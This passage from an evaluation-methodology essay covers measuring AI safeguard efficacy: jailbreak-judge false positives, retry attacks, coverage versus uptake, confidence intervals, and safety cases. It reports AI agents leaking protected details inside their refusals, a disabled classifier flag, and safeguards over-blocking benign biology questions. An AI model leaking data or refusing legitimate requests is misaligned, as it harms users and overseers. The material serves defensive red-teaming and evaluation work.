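In a fully blocked category, a is 0, so a judge with a 5% false-positive rate reports a 5% success rate. Suppose a safeguard is always in force, never leaks, and covers three of four categories with 250 attackers each. All 250 real failures are due to missing coverage. The judge adds about 38 false failures in the covered categories, so the estimators give an uptake of 0.95 and a p_s of 0.83, when both should be 1. They attribute about 50 failures to incomplete uptake, even though uptake was complete.

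When attackers can retry, the judge's false positives look like a leak. If the judge wrongly marks 5% of blocked replies as harmful, and its errors are independent, 14% of blocked attackers appear to succeed within three attempts and 64% within twenty. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found this problem in a popular attack that samples many replies and keeps the one most likely to be harmful. The attack's reported success rate fell sharply once the researchers corrected for false positives. They recommend collecting several apparent successes per goal instead of stopping at the first.

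Missed successes distort the division less, provided the judge misses the same share everywhere. A judge that recognises half of all successes would halve every count for Safeguard A in both arms, leaving p_s at 0.5 and uptake at 0.8. However, missed successes also shrink the sample, sometimes severely. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared judges with human votes on 596 replies. A purpose-built classifier recognised 97% of the harmful ones, while three general-purpose models recognised between 6% and 65%. *Catching One in Five* (2026) points out that if a judge reports no successes at all, no correction can recover the true rate without human labels.

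Error rates that differ between arms or categories are more troublesome. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on two systems each succeed half the time and a judge is 80% accurate on both. The judge reports success rates of 46% and 60% because it makes different kinds of error on each system. Guarded and unguarded models may well differ in this way, since a partial refusal reads differently from full compliance. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges' accuracy varied with the attack, the model and the category of harm.

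An evaluator who knows the error rates can reverse the formula, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains:

a = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

The judge's error rates must be estimated from human labels, ideally from each arm and category, and these estimates are uncertain too. If people check 100 blocked replies and find that the judge wrongly flagged 5, its false-positive rate could be from about 1% to 9%. A measured failure rate of 5% would then be compatible with a true rate from 0% to about 4%. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to include this uncertainty in a test of whether a failure rate is below a limit. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within their permitted scope, reports corrected rates beside the uncorrected ones, which is a cautious choice.

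When failures are few, having people check every apparent success in the guarded arms is simpler. In the example above, they would read about 288 replies to remove the 38 false ones.

### Checking the model's conditions

The design makes it possible to test most of the conditions of Edlefsen's some-or-none model.

| Condition | Check | What to report if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The safeguard causes no failures | Look for goals that succeed only with it on | Failures caused and prevented, separately, with no p_s |
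| No leaks | Count covered failures in the always-on arm, and repeat attempts | "Incomplete uptake or leaks", with the blocking rate per attempt |
| Nothing changes during the test | Compare results by date and version | A separate division for each version |
| Attackers are independent | Trace shared jailbreaks in the logs | Intervals based on whole teams |
| Uptake is unrelated to category | Compare uptake logs by category | Uptake and failures for each category |
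| Each category is wholly covered or wholly uncovered | Look for partial protection in the always-on arm | Efficacy by category, and a lower bound on p_s |

Some goals will succeed with the safeguard on and fail with it off just by chance, so the evaluator needs a second unguarded run for comparison. If each of 200 goals has a 30% chance of success without the safeguard, about 42 will succeed in the second unguarded run after failing in the first. If 70 goals succeeded in the guarded run after failing in the first unguarded run, that would suggest the safeguard was causing some goals to succeed.

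*CoSec* (2026) describes how that can happen. The researchers instructed AI agents working in shared online spaces not to disclose protected information. Sometimes an agent refused to write to a shared file but repeated the protected details in its refusal. With the same underlying model, the instruction reduced the violation rate from 83% to 59% in one agent framework but left it at 96% in another. Testing in only one framework could therefore mislead evaluators about how well the safeguard works across a deployment.

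Updates are hard to avoid because developers want to fix faults quickly. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that retrains its safeguards every 24 hours on newly found jailbreaks. Suppose Safeguard A faces 500 attackers in one week, is then extended to cover the fourth category, and faces another 500 the next week. It fails 200 times in the first week and 100 times in the second. Pooling the weeks gives a p_s of 0.33, which is a fair average for the whole test but useless for planning, because wider coverage can no longer prevent any failures. The model's check also fails, because the efficacy of 0.7 exceeds the bound of 0.6. The evaluator should freeze the safeguard or, if that would be unsafe, randomise attackers between arms within each version.

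Uneven uptake can look like a coverage gap, as in the invented case where a system applied strict refusal rules to most cyber attackers but to no fraudsters. A test arm with the rules always on would reveal the mistake, because neither group would succeed in it. Every failure in deployment must then be due to incomplete uptake, and evaluators could use the logs to find where uptake was lowest.

### How many failures are enough

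The precision of p_s depends mainly on the number of residual failures. Let x_v be the number of *targeted* failures in the guarded arm, x_p the number in the control arm, and p_vG and p_pG their shares of all failures in each arm. A standard approximation gives

standard error of log(1 − p_s) = √[(1 − p_vG)/x_v + (1 − p_pG)/x_p]

With 100 attackers per arm, Safeguard A has 40 failures, 15 of them targeted, and the control arm has 100 failures, 75 of them targeted. The standard error of log(1 − p_s) is √(0.625/15 + 0.25/75), or 0.21. The 95% interval for 1 − p_s is 0.5 × exp(±1.96 × 0.21), so p_s lies between 0.24 and 0.67. With 1,000 attackers per arm and the same proportions, the interval for p_s narrows to 0.43 to 0.56.

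This formula assumes that attackers choose their goals at random. Fixing equal numbers in each category narrows the intervals, because A's fourth category always contributes the same number of failures. The table's last column uses this design and gives the number of failures that need only wider coverage minus the number that need only fuller deployment.

| Residual failures under A | p_s, random goals | p_s, fixed categories | Advantage of wider coverage |
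|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.24 to 0.67 | 0.34 to 0.62 | 5 (−4 to 14) |
| 400 | 0.43 to 0.56 | 0.45 to 0.54 | 50 (21 to 79) |

With 40 failures, the developer would know that both faults were substantial but not which repair would prevent more failures. With 400, the developer would also know that fixing uneven coverage would prevent more failures than fixing incomplete uptake.

The 400 failures must be reasonably independent. If 100 testers each attempted ten goals per arm, and results from the same tester had a correlation of 0.2, the 400 failures would carry about as much information as 143 independent ones. The random-goals interval would widen to between 0.38 and 0.60.

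The stronger a safeguard is, the more attempts it takes to collect a large sample of failures. Anthropic's 10,000-prompt test of its first classifiers found about 440 failures. Gray Swan's automated attacks on Claude Fable 5.1 produced two, far too few to divide between uneven coverage and incomplete uptake.

### Using the result in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. In the example from Clymer and colleagues, a hypothetical developer argues that an AI assistant keeps the expected harm from misuse below a set threshold. A red team measures how long it takes to get harmful requests past the safeguards. An "uplift model" then combines those times with experts' estimates of how many people would attempt serious harm, how long they would persist, and how much damage each success would do.

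Evidence about uptake would help assess the safety case's claim that the safeguards in the test are a conservative stand-in for those in deployment. If A's developer tested it only with the safeguard always on, the red team would find 250 failures per 1,000 attackers, but there would be 400 in deployment. The safety case also includes the claim that the safeguards will stay in place, based on the developer's own commitments and a judgement that no outsider is likely to be both motivated and able to remove the safeguards. Neither would have ruled out the internal flag that switched off Anthropic's classifiers on contractor traffic.

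Evidence about coverage is also relevant to whether the test requests represent what attackers would ask for. If the red team's requests came only from the three categories A covers, the always-on test would find no failures.

The developer could add the division to the case as three counts. Of A's 400 failures per 1,000 attackers, wider coverage alone would prevent 200, fuller deployment alone would prevent 150, and preventing the other 50 would take both. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's plan for a "Safeguards Report" that covers, for each route to severe harm, the relevant safeguards, their efficacy and the remaining risk. The counts would fit there, with a separate set for each route.

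By these counts, A's developer should widen coverage first, but the counts weight a trivial failure the same as a catastrophic one. Suppose a failure in A's first category does 100 units of damage and a failure in any other category does one. Wider coverage would prevent 200 units of damage, all in the fourth category. Fuller deployment would prevent 50 failures in each of the three covered categories, or 5,100 units of damage, so it should come first. The uplift model includes damage per success, but only as an average for a single route to harm. To compare repairs across categories, the developer would need a damage estimate for each category.

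Replies that give partial help are also hard to count, because the division needs a yes-or-no outcome. Clymer and colleagues grade each reply from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unguarded model would give. To use such grades, the evaluator has to choose a cutoff in advance and should check whether a different one would change the preferred repair.

The speed and side effects of each repair also matter. The hypothetical developer promises to correct a dangerous deployment within a month, restricting access if necessary. Switching a safeguard on for an unguarded route might take a day, while training it to cover a new category could take much longer. Either repair could also block more legitimate requests. Mahato set a 20% limit on interventions against benign biology questions, but the upper confidence bounds for the two safeguard set-ups in the follow-up study were 52% and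 41%. The evaluator should therefore also run harmless requests through every arm.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that safety cases need attention throughout a system's life. A division of failures also goes out of date after the first repair. If A were repaired to cover all four categories, the remaining 200 failures would all be due to incomplete uptake, and p_s would be zero.
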